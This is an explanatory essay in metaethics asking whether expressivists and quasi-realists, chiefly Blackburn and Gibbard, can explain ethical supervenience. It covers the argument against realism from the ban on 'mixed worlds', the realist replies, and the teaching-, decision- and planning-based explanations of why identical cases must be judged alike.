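# Can expressivists explain ethical supervenience and the reliability of ethical judgement?

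## What do expressivists and quasi-realists claim?

Expressivism is a theory about what people do when they call things right or wrong, good or bad. It belongs to metaethics, the study of ethical judgement itself, as distinct from first-order ethics, which is about which judgements to make. Whether eating meat is wrong is a first-order question, while a metaethical question is what kind of thought the judgement that it is wrong is, and whether any fact corresponds to it. Expressivists answer that the thought is fundamentally a desire-like attitude, such as disapproval, and that ethical sentences get their meaning from the attitudes they express. Their main opponents are realists, who think ethical judgements represent ethical facts that do not depend on our attitudes. Expressivism began as a theory of moral language, but most of its defenders now extend it to evaluative and normative judgements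 generally, and the word "ethical" can stand for all of them.

Expressivism rests on a contrast between beliefs and desires. Somebody who believes there is ice cream in an empty freezer is mistaken and should give up the belief. Somebody who merely wants ice cream isn't mistaken when the freezer is empty, and the remedy is to buy some. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, while desires and other non-cognitive states have a world-to-mind one. Simon Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue* (2023), in which a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist argue, applies the contrast to ethics. Its expressivist holds that we use words like "right" and "ought" to present our attitudes, policies and prohibitions to other people and try to get them to feel the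 same way.

Köhler (2021), in *How to Have Your Quasi-Cake and Quasi-Eat It Too*, divides expressivism into two theses. The first is that the meaning of any declarative sentence, ethical or not, comes from the judgement it expresses. The second is that ethical judgements have a directive role, regulating belief, intention and emotion, whereas ordinary descriptive judgements have a representational role. So "Snow is white" gets its meaning from expressing the belief that snow is white, and "Eating meat is wrong" gets its meaning from expressing disapproval of eating meat. On the simplest version of the theory, this disapproval is the judgement that eating meat is wrong, rather than a reaction to a further belief that eating meat has a property of wrongness.

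Expressing disapproval is different from saying that you disapprove. A theatre audience can tell the cast that it dislikes the play, or it can boo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* uses a similar comparison to distinguish expressivism from subjectivism, the view that "Eating meat is wrong" means something like "I disapprove of eating meat". If subjectivists were right, a vegetarian and a butcher who seem to disagree could both be telling the truth, because each would be describing their own state of mind. Expressivists avoid this result by holding that the two are expressing their attitudes rather than reporting them, and that these attitudes conflict in the way that two plans for the same dinner conflict.

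Expressivists disagree about which attitude ethical judgements express. A. J. Ayer, who gave the best-known statement of the early version in the 1930s, compared the word "wrongly" in "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" to a tone of horror. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard initially proposed that normative judgements express the acceptance of norms, so that calling an act irrational roughly expresses acceptance of norms that forbid it. He later replaced norms with plans, including plans for situations one will never be in, such as other people's. All these states guide action, which expressivists count in their favour. Someone who judges that she ought to give up meat is normally motivated to some degree to do so, which is puzzling if the judgement is a belief and beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. Critics reply that some people make such judgements and feel no motivation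 at all.

### Realism and its facts

Expressivism also attracted philosophers because it let them avoid saying what ethical facts are, a question that divides realists. Naturalists take ethical facts to be natural facts. In the example from Blackburn's dialogue, goodness might simply be the creation of happiness, in which case finding out what is good is an empirical matter. Non-naturalists deny that ethical facts are natural facts. Ingram's *I Can't Relax! You're Driving Me Quasi!* (2015) sets out a non-naturalist position on which moral properties are outside the scope of the natural and social sciences, do not reduce to descriptive properties, and do not depend on how anyone responds or would respond to them. Golub's *Expressivism and the Reliability Challenge* (2017) adds that some naturalists give ethical facts a causal role in explaining our ethical judgements, whereas non-naturalists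 typically hold that ethical facts cause nothing.

Much of this dispute goes back to G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that however fully one describes a thing in natural terms, a competent speaker can still ask without confusion whether it is good. Moore concluded that goodness is a property of its own kind, not identical to any natural property. Naturalists now answer that the question can stay open even if goodness is a natural property, since a person may understand both "water" and "H2O" and still wonder whether they are the same stuff. Expressivists held instead that the question stays open because the function of "good" is not to name a property, natural or otherwise, and a person who has all the descriptions still has to settle what to favour.

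Early expressivists therefore seemed not to need an account of ethical facts. If "Eating meat is wrong" expresses disapproval rather than a belief that could be true or false, then nothing in the world has to correspond to it. Questions about how we come to know ethical facts don't arise either. As Golub observes, a philosopher who denies that ethical claims express beliefs capable of truth has not said that our ethical beliefs are reliable, and so doesn't have to explain why they would be.

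### Quasi-realism and truth

But people do not talk as if this were so. They say that Anna believes Ben is a good person, that it is true that eating meat is wrong, that they might be mistaken about abortion, and that with enough thought we could come to know whether giving to charity is required. Köhler collects such remarks, which the ancestors of expressivism tended to treat as nonsensical or confused. J. L. Mackie (1977) agreed with the early expressivists that there are no ethical facts, but thought that ordinary ethical language presupposes them and is therefore in error. Blackburn found this view no more attractive than realism. In *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy*, an interview with Dall'Agnol (2002), he recalled thinking that ordinary talk was in perfect order, and that philosophers were mistaken to demand some special fact to support it.

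Blackburn calls the resulting programme quasi-realism. Quasi-realists start from expressivism and try to earn the right to say, with everyone else, that ethical claims are true, objective and sometimes known. Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022), in *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*, stress that quasi-realists aim to imitate the practice that seems to support realism, not the realist's theory of that practice. In a common strategy they describe, the quasi-realist first interprets a realist-sounding assumption without presupposing any metaethical theory, and then argues that the assumption, so interpreted, fits with expressivism. For example, expressivists must reject the assumption that ethical judgements are beliefs if a belief is by definition a state whose job is to represent the world. But ordinary speakers may mean only that ethical judgements are stances that have logical consequences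 and that people can dispute, support and undermine. Expressivists can try to show that attitudes meet that description.

The best-known obstacle for expressivists is the Frege-Geach problem of explaining what ethical words mean in conditional and negated sentences. Someone who says "If teasing the cat is wrong, then so is paying a child to tease it" need not disapprove of teasing the cat, yet "wrong" must keep its usual meaning there if the sentence is to be used in valid arguments. Expressivists have offered several solutions, all disputed. We can grant them one for the sake of argument, because they would still face the demand to explain ethical facts.

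Expressivists can then explain "It is true that eating meat is wrong" fairly easily. Minimalists about truth hold that calling a claim true adds nothing to making the claim. The word "true" is still useful for generalising and abbreviating. For example, a juror can say "Everything the witness said is true" without repeating the testimony, or even remembering all of it. If minimalists are right, then once Blackburn has an account of what someone does in saying "It is wrong to steal", the same account covers "It is true that it is wrong to steal", as he explained to Dall'Agnol. Likewise, to say that it is a fact that eating meat is wrong is just to say that eating meat is wrong. Sinclair and Chamberlain add that anyone who thinks murder is wrong can say that this is true and infer that at least one moral truth exists. Both steps only restate the ordinary moral claim that murder is wrong.

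Minimalism makes moral claims intelligible without settling whether, for example, eating meat is wrong. A quasi-realist who sees nothing wrong with eating meat will say that it is false that eating meat is wrong, and will be as entitled to the word "false" as an opponent is to the word "true". Köhler distinguishes making such claims intelligible from defending their truth, and calls the first task "conciliatory expressivism".

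Blackburn calls this quick route "fast-track" quasi-realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and Quasi-realism* explains that expressivists on this track secure the word "true" for ethical sentences and let the rest of the realist vocabulary follow. Blackburn also pursues a slow track, on which expressivists make sense of each realist-sounding construction in turn, and he thinks the fast track is safer with the slow one to support it. He accepts minimalism only up to a point. He told Dall'Agnol that expressivists may be able to do without a robust notion of truth but need a robust notion of representation, because without one they could no longer contrast "There is a table there" with "It is good to be nice to your children". A well-known difficulty for the programme is whether any such contrast survives or quasi-realism ends up indistinguishable from realism.

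### Objectivity

"Eating meat would be wrong even if we all approved of it" looks harder for expressivists to explain. If judging something wrong is disapproving of it, one might expect nothing to be wrong where nobody disapproves. Blackburn and Gibbard reply that this confuses two attitudes to an imagined case. In a world where everyone, ourselves included, approves of genocide, our attitude is approval. But our actual attitude towards that imagined genocide, as Golub points out on their behalf, is still disapproval. When we say that genocide would be wrong even if we all approved of it, we express our actual attitude, and the imagined approval is just part of the situation we are judging.

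Some attitudes depend on what other people think. A person may disapprove of a hand gesture only because people find it insulting, and she will stop disapproving when she imagines a country where nobody minds it. Disapproval of genocide persists even when she imagines a country that accepts it. According to expressivists, someone who calls it an objective fact that genocide is wrong expresses this unconditional kind of attitude.

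The account turns a claim that sounds like metaphysics into a claim within ethics. Sun (2022), in *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence*, gives it a precise form. Let *x* be something we evaluate and M an ethical predicate such as "wrong". To say that *x*'s being M is independent of what I think is to deny two conditionals:

- If I thought *x* is M, then *x* would be M.
- If I did not think *x* is M, then *x* would not be M.

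Quasi-realists treat accepting these conditionals as adopting a policy of basing one's ethical commitments on one's beliefs about which commitments one has. Denying the conditionals means rejecting that policy. In deciding whether eating meat is wrong, one should look at such things as what happens to the animals, not at one's own opinion. The denial therefore has to be defended with ethical arguments. Köhler's quasi-realist would argue that, on the best ethical theories, an action's ethical status depends on something other than what we think or feel about it.

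Sun objects that hardly anybody understands mind-independence in this way. Most metaethicists, who are competent speakers of the language, take it to be a claim about ethics, made from outside. If they are right, the quasi-realists' mistake is easy to explain, since expressivism leaves no room for such a claim. If quasi-realists are right, it is harder to explain why everyone else is mistaken, because a claim within ethics is compatible with any metaethical theory and realists would have no motive to misread it. Sun allows that ordinary speakers might be prone to the same misreading, but doubts that quasi-realists can explain why without an ad hoc story. The objection has some force, but it assumes that people can generally tell whether they are speaking within ethics or about it. One would expect them to confuse the two especially in sentences that embed an ethical word in a counterfactual.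 The objection may also help quasi-realists, because if their words mean less than the realist's, they may have less to explain.

If the quasi-realist programme succeeds, Blackburn and Gibbard can say that some things are wrong, that it is true and a fact that they are wrong, and that they would be wrong whatever we thought. Non-naturalist realists say the same, and so face two difficult questions. The first is why things that are alike in every other respect cannot differ ethically. The second is how our ethical judgements came to be largely correct, as we suppose they are, if ethical facts do not depend on them. Early expressivists could decline both questions because they did not speak of ethical facts. Later expressivists do speak of them, though they add that to speak of an ethical fact is only to make an ethical claim. This raises the question of whether they must now give the same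 explanations as realists.

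## Why does ethical supervenience need explaining?

Suppose that a bank manager acts wrongly in embezzling her clients' money. Now imagine a second manager, at another bank, whose embezzlement is exactly like hers. The sum, the method, the clients' trust, the use of the money and all the effects are the same. It seems that the second embezzlement could not be right if the first is wrong. This example is adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics*, and other acts, serious or trivial, would illustrate the point equally well. It is natural to generalise that there can be no ethical difference between two things without some other difference between them. Philosophers say that ethical properties *supervene* on certain other properties, called the base properties.

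R. M. Hare, who began the modern discussion in 1952, imagined two pictures, P and Q, hanging side by side, one a replica of the other. A visitor can say that they are exactly alike except that P is signed and Q is not. If she says that they are exactly alike except that P is good and Q is not, people will ask what makes P better, and if she insists that nothing does, they will suspect that she has not understood "good". Franzén points out in *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* that a signed picture must also differ from an unsigned one in some further way, such as having extra paint in a corner. But we know from the meaning of "signed" what sort of difference to look for, which apparently isn't true of "good".

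Henry Sidgwick remarked that we tolerate arbitrariness in physical facts but not in judgements of right and wrong. It may be a brute fact that one atom decayed this morning and its neighbour did not, but hardly anyone would accept as a brute fact that one embezzlement was wrong and an otherwise identical one was not.

However, supervenience is only a pattern in how ethical and base properties vary together. Asserting it doesn't explain the pattern, or even imply that the ethical properties depend on the base ones, since every set of properties supervenes on itself without depending on itself. Some versions of the supervenience principle are harder to explain than others.

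### Weak, strong and mixed versions

The usual versions employ the idea of a possible world, meaning a complete way things might have been. Let A be the family of ethical properties and B the family of base properties, and read □ as "necessarily". Weak supervenience is then:

□(∀F in A)(∀x)[Fx → (∃G in B)(Gx & (∀y)(Gy → Fy))]

Weak supervenience is the thesis that, necessarily, if anything has an ethical property F, it has some base property G such that everything with G has F. G may be very complicated. In the bank manager's case, F could be wrongness and G the property of fitting a full description of what she did and of everything that came before and after it. If weak supervenience holds, any other act in her world that fits the description is wrong too.

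Acts in other worlds are another matter. Weak supervenience allows for a world in which acts are right whenever they maximise happiness, and another, "Kantian" world in which they are right whenever they satisfy the categorical imperative. The same embezzlement, with the same history and the same consequences, might be wrong in one world and right in another. Strong supervenience excludes this by means of a second □:

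□(∀F in A)(∀x)[Fx → (∃G in B)(Gx & □(∀y)(Gy → Fy))]

Now whatever has G has F in every possible world. (There is also a global version, which compares whole worlds instead of individual things. Strong supervenience entails it, while the converse is controversial.)

The strong version fits our convictions better. Franzén quotes James Dreier's argument about St Francis, another of Hare's examples. We seem to know, without checking, that nobody is just like Francis in every descriptive respect but less good. We seem to know in the same way that nobody could have been like that, and that Francis himself could not have been morally different without differing in some other way.

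Each box could stand for conceptual or metaphysical necessity. It is conceptually necessary that bachelors are unmarried, and anyone who understands the words can know this. On the usual view, it is metaphysically necessary that gold atoms have 79 protons. Nothing with a different number could be gold, but chemists had to discover this, and people can understand the word "gold" without having heard of protons. If both boxes expressed conceptual necessity, every wrong act would have a base description that entailed its wrongness in virtue of what the words mean. Few philosophers believe this. A utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about whether it was wrong to break a promise do not seem to disagree about what "wrong" means.

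Most of those who hold that supervenience is a conceptual truth therefore read the outer box as conceptual and the inner one as metaphysical. On this mixed reading, it is a conceptual truth that whatever has an ethical property has some base property that metaphysically necessitates it. Anyone who understands the word "wrong" can then know that some base property of the embezzlement necessitates its wrongness, without knowing which one. Atiq (2020), in *Supervenience, Repeatability, & Expressivism*, reports relative agreement on this reading. The mixed reading was not available to Hare and Blackburn. According to Franzén, they settled for weak supervenience mainly because they accepted the empiricist doctrine that all necessity is conceptual, and they could not accept a strong version with two conceptual boxes.

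### Judgements and properties

All of these principles are about properties. They are versions of *ontological* supervenience, and a philosopher who denies that there are ethical properties may reject them. James Klagge pointed out in 1988 that one can state a principle about judgements instead. *Ascriptive* supervenience is the principle that it is a mistake to treat two cases as ethically different while believing them to be alike in all base respects.

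The ontological and ascriptive principles are different claims. Suppose an auditor believes that two embezzlements were alike in every base respect, but judges the first wrong and the second not. If she has overlooked that a gang was holding the second embezzler's children, both of her verdicts may be true, and the two acts are no counterexample to ontological supervenience. She has still made a mistake, because she could not have known of any difference that would justify treating the acts differently. Philosophers who accept the ascriptive principle need to say what sort of mistake this is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several candidates: she might have a false or unjustified belief, be misusing ethical words, or be guilty of an ethical failing such as unfairness. The most common view is that the mistake is conceptual.

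An early expressivist could accept ascriptive supervenience without saying anything about ethical properties, since it is a constraint on attitudes and the people who have them. Realists can accept it too, and for them it follows naturally from the ontological principle. If the acts cannot differ in wrongness without differing in some base respect, then the auditor's three beliefs, one of which is that the acts were alike, cannot all be true.

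### The ban on mixed worlds

Blackburn turned supervenience into an argument against realism in "Moral Realism" (1971), and revised it in *Spreading the Word* (1984) and "Supervenience Revisited" (1985). The versions differ, but the following reconstruction stays close to that of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

1. It is a conceptual truth that acts alike in all base respects are alike ethically.
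2. No base description of an act, however full, conceptually entails that the act is wrong or that it is not wrong.
3. So, if D is a full base description of an act, it is conceptually possible that an act fitting D is wrong, and also conceptually possible that an act fitting D is not wrong. (From 2.)
4. But it is not conceptually possible that a single world contains two acts fitting D of which one is wrong and the other is not. (From 1.)
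5. Realists cannot explain why both 3 and 4 should be true.

Blackburn calls a world with two such acts a "mixed world". He complains that for a realist the combination of 3 and 4 is a mystery. The two are consistent, and he doesn't suggest otherwise.

If a world contains ten embezzlements that all fit D, and each is either wrong or not wrong, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways of distributing the verdicts. If we go only by what D conceptually entails, we have no reason to exclude any of them, since D leaves it open for each act whether it is wrong. Yet supervenience permits only two, the one on which all ten acts are wrong and the one on which none is. The ban on mixed worlds excludes the other 1,022. By contrast, ten houses built to the same floor plan can be occupied or empty in any of 1,024 combinations, because the plan doesn't settle whether anyone is at home.

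On the realist's view, wrongness looks rather like being occupied. "Wrong" and D pick out different properties, and no conceptual link takes us from D to wrongness or to its absence. We would then expect that something that fits D could be either wrong or not wrong. In a passage from *Spreading the Word* that Noonan quotes in *Blackburn's Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism* (2020), Blackburn compares the situation to one in which some people who share certain natural features act rightly and others act wrongly, yet for no apparent reason the two groups may never visit the same place. Expressivists, by contrast, he thought, can explain the ban by the purpose for which we make ethical judgements.

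The argument was especially awkward for realists who followed Moore. They had challenged their opponents to produce a natural description that entails goodness, confident that nobody could. Wright (1985), in a review of *Spreading the Word*, observed that such a realist should be just as disconcerted by supervenience. If goodness were a quality of its own kind, nothing should prevent it from varying independently of the natural qualities with which it happens to occur. Wright thought this a nice point, but added that it supports Blackburn's own view only if that view explains supervenience better and no form of realism explains it equally well.

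Many critics have objected that there is nothing here to explain. If strong supervenience is true, and even one possible act fitting D is wrong, then every possible act fitting D is wrong. No possible world then contains acts that fit D and are not wrong, so there aren't two groups for a ban to keep apart. Sydney Shoemaker wrote in 1987 that "Blackburn is trying to explain a non-fact". In the example of the ten embezzlements, only one of the two remaining distributions is metaphysically possible, though we may not know which.

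According to Franzén, most philosophers now think this objection defeats Blackburn's argument, but that seems too quick. The objection succeeds if "possible" means metaphysically possible, but the steps above concern conceptual possibility, where the pattern remains. A competent speaker who has no idea whether the ten acts are wrong still knows that they are all wrong or all not wrong. Noonan makes a similar point in defence of the 1971 version, which did not mention possible worlds. It required only that we can know *a priori*, without investigating the world, that things alike in natural respects are alike morally, and that we cannot derive a moral verdict *a priori* from a natural description. A realist can accept strong supervenience and still owe an explanation of this pattern.

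### What realists reply

Some realists reject step 1. They may agree that ethical properties supervene but deny that this is a conceptual truth. The evidence that it is conceptual is mostly that we are puzzled when someone like Hare's visitor denies it. Matthew Kramer and Gerald Harrison have questioned whether our puzzlement shows so much. Perhaps supervenience is so obvious that, when someone seems to deny it, the charitable assumption is that she means something else. That assumption is less plausible when the denial comes with a careful argument, as it sometimes does in philosophy journals. If these realists are right, the ban on mixed worlds is not a fact about concepts, and Blackburn cannot simply restate his argument in metaphysical terms. He would need the premise that no base description metaphysically necessitates a verdict, which contradicts strong supervenience. But these realists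 still believe in a necessary connection between base and ethical properties, and they need a metaphysical account of it.

A realist can also reject step 2. Frank Jackson argued in 1998 that ethical concepts can in principle be analysed in base terms. If he is right, D does entail a verdict, although the entailment may be too complicated for anyone to notice. Only one distribution of verdicts over the ten acts is then conceptually possible, just as ten figures drawn with the same three straight sides must all be triangles. Dreier has suggested that Blackburn begs the question against realists of this sort. They do have to say what is wrong with Moore's open question argument, whose force has long been disputed. Another problem for their position is that it implies that either the utilitarian or the Kantian is making a conceptual mistake.

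Other realists accept steps 1 to 4 and dispute only the last step. Russ Shafer-Landau has argued that the pattern merely reflects the limits of what we can learn from concepts. Wright had already suggested in his review how this might work. Our concept of a moral quality might include that it is some natural quality or other, while we can learn which one only from experience.

Noonan develops the suggestion with an example from Gareth Evans, who introduced "Julius" as a name for whoever invented the zip. The inventor was Whitcomb Judson. Suppose ten people have exactly the same acquaintances, including Judson. Someone who understands the name "Julius" but doesn't know who invented the zip cannot tell, even from a full list of these acquaintances, whether the ten people know Julius. She can tell that if one of them does, they all do. So she can use her concepts alone to rule out all but two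 of the 1,024 possible combinations: either all ten know Julius or none of them does. She can then find out which is true by looking up the zip's inventor in an encyclopedia. The pattern is the same as with the embezzlements, and it is not mysterious.

In Noonan's moral version, which he takes from Hume, "virtue" names whatever natural property belongs to just those character traits that give us a feeling of approval. If Hume was right, this is the property of being useful or agreeable to oneself or others. Nobody could have learned this by reflecting on the word "virtue", but anyone who understands the word knows that traits alike in every natural respect are alike in virtue.

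This reply seems to show that step 5 is false as a claim about realists in general. But non-naturalists can't use it, because they deny that virtue is a natural property. If Noonan is right about what "virtue" means, Moore was denying something true by definition, which is hard to believe of someone who used ethical words as competently as anybody. The "us" in the definition also raises a difficulty. Noonan concedes that if a reincarnated samurai says that honour killing is not wrong, and one of us says that it is, the two may not be disagreeing, because each is talking about the responses of a different group. Many realists became realists to avoid that sort of conclusion.

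The least ambitious reply is that we chose our concepts this way. Jonas Olson, an error theorist, has suggested something like this. The features in steps 1 and 2 are consistent, so people could introduce a concept that has both, and perhaps they did with "wrong". We could also stipulate that a pebble may be "blick" or not, that pebbles alike in all other respects are alike in blickness, and that nothing else follows from the meaning of the word. It would then be no mystery that a beach can't have two otherwise identical pebbles of which only one is blick, but nobody would have any use for the word. We want to know why people everywhere should have an ethical vocabulary with this peculiar feature, and Blackburn claims an advantage in explaining that. A realist who stops at the stipulation has left the feature unexplained. A few are content with that. Shafer-Landau's *Supervenience and moral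 realism* (1994) includes a reply that rejects the need for an explanation, and Zangwill's *Explaining Supervenience* (1997) defends the view that some supervenience relations are brute.

### Is there a principle that everyone should accept?

Nicholas Sturgeon argued in 2009 that the difficulty lies in specifying the "base properties", which the discussion so far has left undefined. If the base consists of natural properties, a theist may object that two acts could be alike in all natural respects yet differ ethically because a god had forbidden only one of them. If it consists of all non-ethical properties, a different problem arises. Some hedonists identify goodness with pleasantness, which makes pleasantness an ethical property. If two situations could differ only in pleasantness, they would then differ ethically without differing in any non-ethical respect. Including every property in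 the base avoids all such objections, but it reduces the principle to the claim that things which differ ethically differ. Jackson proposes defining the base by the descriptive words of our language, but our language may lack words for some of the differences that matter.

Sturgeon, a naturalist, accepts that ethical properties supervene on natural ones. But his reasons are just his reasons for being a naturalist, and he sees no reason for people who reject naturalism to agree. He concludes that every interesting version of the principle is "parochial", acceptable from some metaethical positions but not from others. Väyrynen, in *Normative Appeals to the Natural*, reaches a similar conclusion about the related claim that ethical facts hold solely in virtue of natural facts.

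Several philosophers have looked for a more neutral base. To meet Sturgeon's challenge, Ridge's *Anti-Reductionism and Supervenience* (2007) reformulates supervenience so that the base contains whatever is either non-ethical or descriptive. Tristram McPherson proposed excluding from the base only properties that are ethical in the non-naturalist's special sense, or that one could not define without mentioning such properties. The hedonist's pleasantness and the commands of gods then stay in the base. Naturalists can accept the resulting principle, though for them it is trivially true, since on their view all ethical properties are base properties. Base properties must also be ones that more than one thing can have, or no two acts could share them.

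In *Why believe in normative supervenience?*, Roberts (2018) adopts a base of McPherson's kind and asks what reason there is to believe the mixed principle formulated this way. We expect people to have grounds for their ethical judgements, but the grounds they give are very often ethical themselves. An act was wrong because it was cruel, and cruel because it inflicted gratuitous harm on an innocent person. The harm was gratuitous because nothing justified it, and the person was innocent because she had done nothing wrong. Roberts finds nothing in our concepts to guarantee that such a chain ends in base properties. If it need not end there, then it is not a conceptual truth that some base property necessitates the act's wrongness.

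Roberts extends the point to the thought experiments that philosophers usually use to support supervenience. When we imagine the bank manager's double and cannot imagine her act as right, we think we are holding only base properties fixed. But the original description included the clients' *trust*, and we can easily add further ideas without noticing, such as that the manager *betrayed* them. If we do, we have already assumed that the acts are ethically alike, so it's no surprise that we find them alike.

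The objection weakens the case that supervenience is a conceptual truth more than the case that it is true. Roberts grants that the possibility of an endless chain of ethical grounds doesn't straightforwardly entail that supervenience fails. Base properties might fix whether an act is cruel even if nobody could say how. It is also very hard to believe that, of two acts in worlds alike in all base respects, one could be brave and the other not. Roberts's own argument relies on words like "brave" and "cruel". Roberts could reply that this is only a conviction, and that a non-naturalist has no neutral reason to share it. That may be right, but most non-naturalists do share it.

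Other critics question whether imagination is a good guide here. Alison Hills suggests that we fail to imagine a world like ours in which Hitler was a moral paragon because we are unwilling to try. With a less distasteful example, such as a kindly meant lie that may or may not be permissible, we can imagine it either way. Hattiangadi (2018), in *Moral supervenience*, similarly argues that supervenience fails, since we can conceive of incompatible ethical principles being true and conceivability is in general a good guide to possibility. The usual answer is that these exercises show only our uncertainty. Someone who has forgotten the atomic number of plutonium can imagine that it is 100 or 110, but she doesn't conclude that some plutonium atoms could have 100 protons and others 110. Similarly, someone can be unsure whether the ten embezzlements are wrong but sure that either all of them are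 or none of them are.

Gideon Rosen accepts that supervenience holds with some sort of necessity, but thinks it is weaker than metaphysical necessity. On his view, the basic ethical principles stay true however we imagine changing the non-ethical facts, but they are false in some remote possible worlds. Dreier objects that this makes us depend on a strange sort of luck. In one of those worlds, a parent loves a child exactly as some actual parent does, and the love is evil. It is hard to believe that the actual parent is merely lucky that their love isn't evil too.

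Sturgeon and Roberts may well be right that no interesting version of supervenience is binding on every metaethical view. But Blackburn's argument against realists does not need one. It can use any premise its targets accept, and nearly all realists accept that two otherwise identical embezzlements cannot differ in wrongness. Expressivists accept this too, so they must also explain it.

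## How do expressivists explain why identical cases must be judged alike?

For an expressivist, the auditor who condemns only one of two embezzlements that she believes to be alike in every base respect has a pair of attitudes that do not go together. To explain ascriptive supervenience, expressivists have to say what is wrong with this pair without appealing to a property of wrongness that both acts have or both lack. (Whether such an explanation would also show why ethical *properties* supervene is a separate question, which James Dreier raised in 2015.)

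Perhaps the auditor cannot really make both judgements, because no attitude of the right kind could distinguish between acts she believes to be alike. That would explain why her mistake looks conceptual, like calling a man a married bachelor. Or perhaps she can make both judgements but shouldn't, in which case expressivists need to explain what sort of "shouldn't" this is.

### Teaching, deciding and planning

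R. M. Hare's explanation starts from the use of ethical judgements in teaching. Hare was a prescriptivist, who thought that ethical judgements guide conduct roughly as commands do, and expressivists can take over most of what he said here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that teaching standards is a significant part of the function of moralising, and that we can do it only by getting our audience to see a recognisable pattern. Suppose a senior nurse tells a trainee that he was wrong to wake a patient to take her temperature. He cannot undo it, and Hare remarks, in a passage that Atiq quotes in *Supervenience, Repeatability, & Expressivism*, that there would be no point in censuring someone unless he or somebody else might have to make a similar choice again. So the nurse is teaching a standard, which the trainee can learn only by noticing features he will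 be able to recognise next time, such as that the patient was asleep and the reading could wait. If the nurse then praised him for waking a second patient in exactly the same circumstances, he would not know what to do with a third.

Blackburn's explanation applies even to someone who has nobody to teach. A father wondering whether to read his daughter's diary might know all the relevant facts and remember disapproving when a neighbour did the same in exactly similar circumstances. If his ethical attitudes could differ between cases he believed to be alike, neither the facts nor the memory would help him decide. Blackburn thinks ethical attitudes are for guiding decisions, and attitudes of that kind could not do so. They would also be hard to share. On Blackburn's account, as Atiq describes it, we voice our stable, higher-order desires to invite other people to adopt them, so that we can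 coordinate. The neighbour could hardly adopt the father's attitude to diary-reading if it did not depend on any feature of the cases. Blackburn concluded that a person who ignored supervenience would lack something essential to competence in moral practice, because we moralise in order to choose and rank things by their natural properties.

Allan Gibbard's explanation, in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), depends on what planning is. Suppose a lifeguard, Nora, sees a child in trouble and can either swim out or throw a rope. On a distant planet that matches ours in every detail, her double faces the same choice. Call these situations C1 and C2. Gibbard's plans can cover other people's situations, so Nora can plan for both. Suppose she tries to plan to swim in C1 and throw the rope in C2. Anyone who wanted to follow this plan would first have to know which situation she was in, but nothing she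 could observe would distinguish them.

Gibbard holds that a plan can distinguish between situations only by their "prosaically factual" properties, roughly those that someone could in principle observe. (He would include the properties of ghosts and gods if these were observable.) He therefore thinks that Nora's plan is impossible, not just foolish, just as she can't plan both to swim and not to swim in C1. If ethical judgements are plans, nobody who recognises that Nora's situation and her double's are alike can judge that Nora ought to swim and that her double ought not to.

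Ordinary people haven't made up their minds about most things, so Gibbard needs a further step, which Franzén sets out. Gibbard imagines a *hyperplan*, a plan that specifies which acts are permissible in every conceivable situation. If swimming and throwing are the only options, and at least one of them is permissible, there are three possible verdicts on C1 (only swimming is permissible, only throwing is, or both are) and three on C2, which makes nine combinations. If C1 and C2 cannot be distinguished in a plan, only the three combinations that give both cases the same verdict can be part of a hyperplan. Now suppose that Nora hasn't decided whether swimming is permissible. According to Gibbard, she is still committed to whatever holds on every hyperplan she could reach without changing her mind. On all of them, swimming is permissible in C1 if and only if it is permissible in C2. So she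 is committed to judging the two rescues alike, even though she hasn't yet judged either.

### Why be so consistent?

Hare and Blackburn give good reasons for judging like cases alike, but these reasons may not show that someone who flouts supervenience has failed to make two ethical judgements. Signalling before a turn is useful too, yet a driver who doesn't signal has still turned. Nick Zangwill and Nicholas Sturgeon have pressed objections of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them, consistency may well serve the purposes of ethical talk, but it is unclear why this should make supervenience a conceptual truth. Those purposes also seem to require consistency only in worlds much like ours. The trainee nurse will never work in a hospital where the laws of physics are different, so a standard that didn't extend to such hospitals would serve him just as well.

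Expressivists could reply that a standard without exceptions is easier to teach than one that stops applying in remote possible worlds, because nobody has to learn where it stops. That seems right, but ease of teaching is only another useful feature, and it doesn't help them explain why supervenience is a conceptual truth.

Gibbard's explanation would avoid both difficulties if it worked, because it concerns what plans are rather than what they are good for, and it applies to any two possible situations, however remote. But Matthew Chrisman and Sturgeon have asked why planners must be consistent across all possible situations. Franzén shares the doubt, and suggests that a hyperplanner might enjoy acting on a whim. Gibbard could answer that a planner who likes whims will regard both swimming and throwing as permissible in C1 and in C2, and then do whichever she fancies. This doesn't violate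 supervenience. To violate it, she would have to rule out throwing in C1 but swimming in C2.

But a complete list of instructions containing those two entries doesn't seem contradictory. Nora couldn't follow the list, since she couldn't tell which entry applied to her. Yet Gibbard doesn't generally require people to be able to follow their plans, and he even allows them to plan for situations they could not possibly be in. So it is hard to see why a pair of entries that can't be followed should be impossible instead of just useless.

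Sturgeon also asks why someone who finds inconsistencies among her plans must treat them as "a cause for alarm, or reform", when she might simply be amused. Suppose Nora decided on Monday to swim in C1 and on Tuesday not to swim in C2. Each decision is possible by itself. Atiq points out that this isn't a direct counterexample to Gibbard, whose claim is about what a single plan can contain. Still, people usually make ethical judgements one at a time, and the auditor may have reached her two verdicts in different weeks. To say that she is making a mistake, Gibbard needs a norm requiring planners to make their separate plans consistent, and he must then explain the norm's authority.

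Expressivists might explain this requirement by a further attitude. We disapprove of embezzlement, and we also disapprove of people who condemn one embezzlement and excuse another just like it. Meyers (2012), in *Expressivism, Constructivism, and the Supervenience of Moral Properties*, objects that disapproval of inconsistency is merely a contingent attitude. Expressivists can reply, as they do about genocide, that we still disapprove of inconsistency when we imagine people who don't mind it. But this explanation turns the auditor's mistake into an ethical failing, like unfairness. If a tribe had no objection to inconsistency, we would judge its members unfair, but we would have no grounds for thinking that they had misunderstood the word "wrong".

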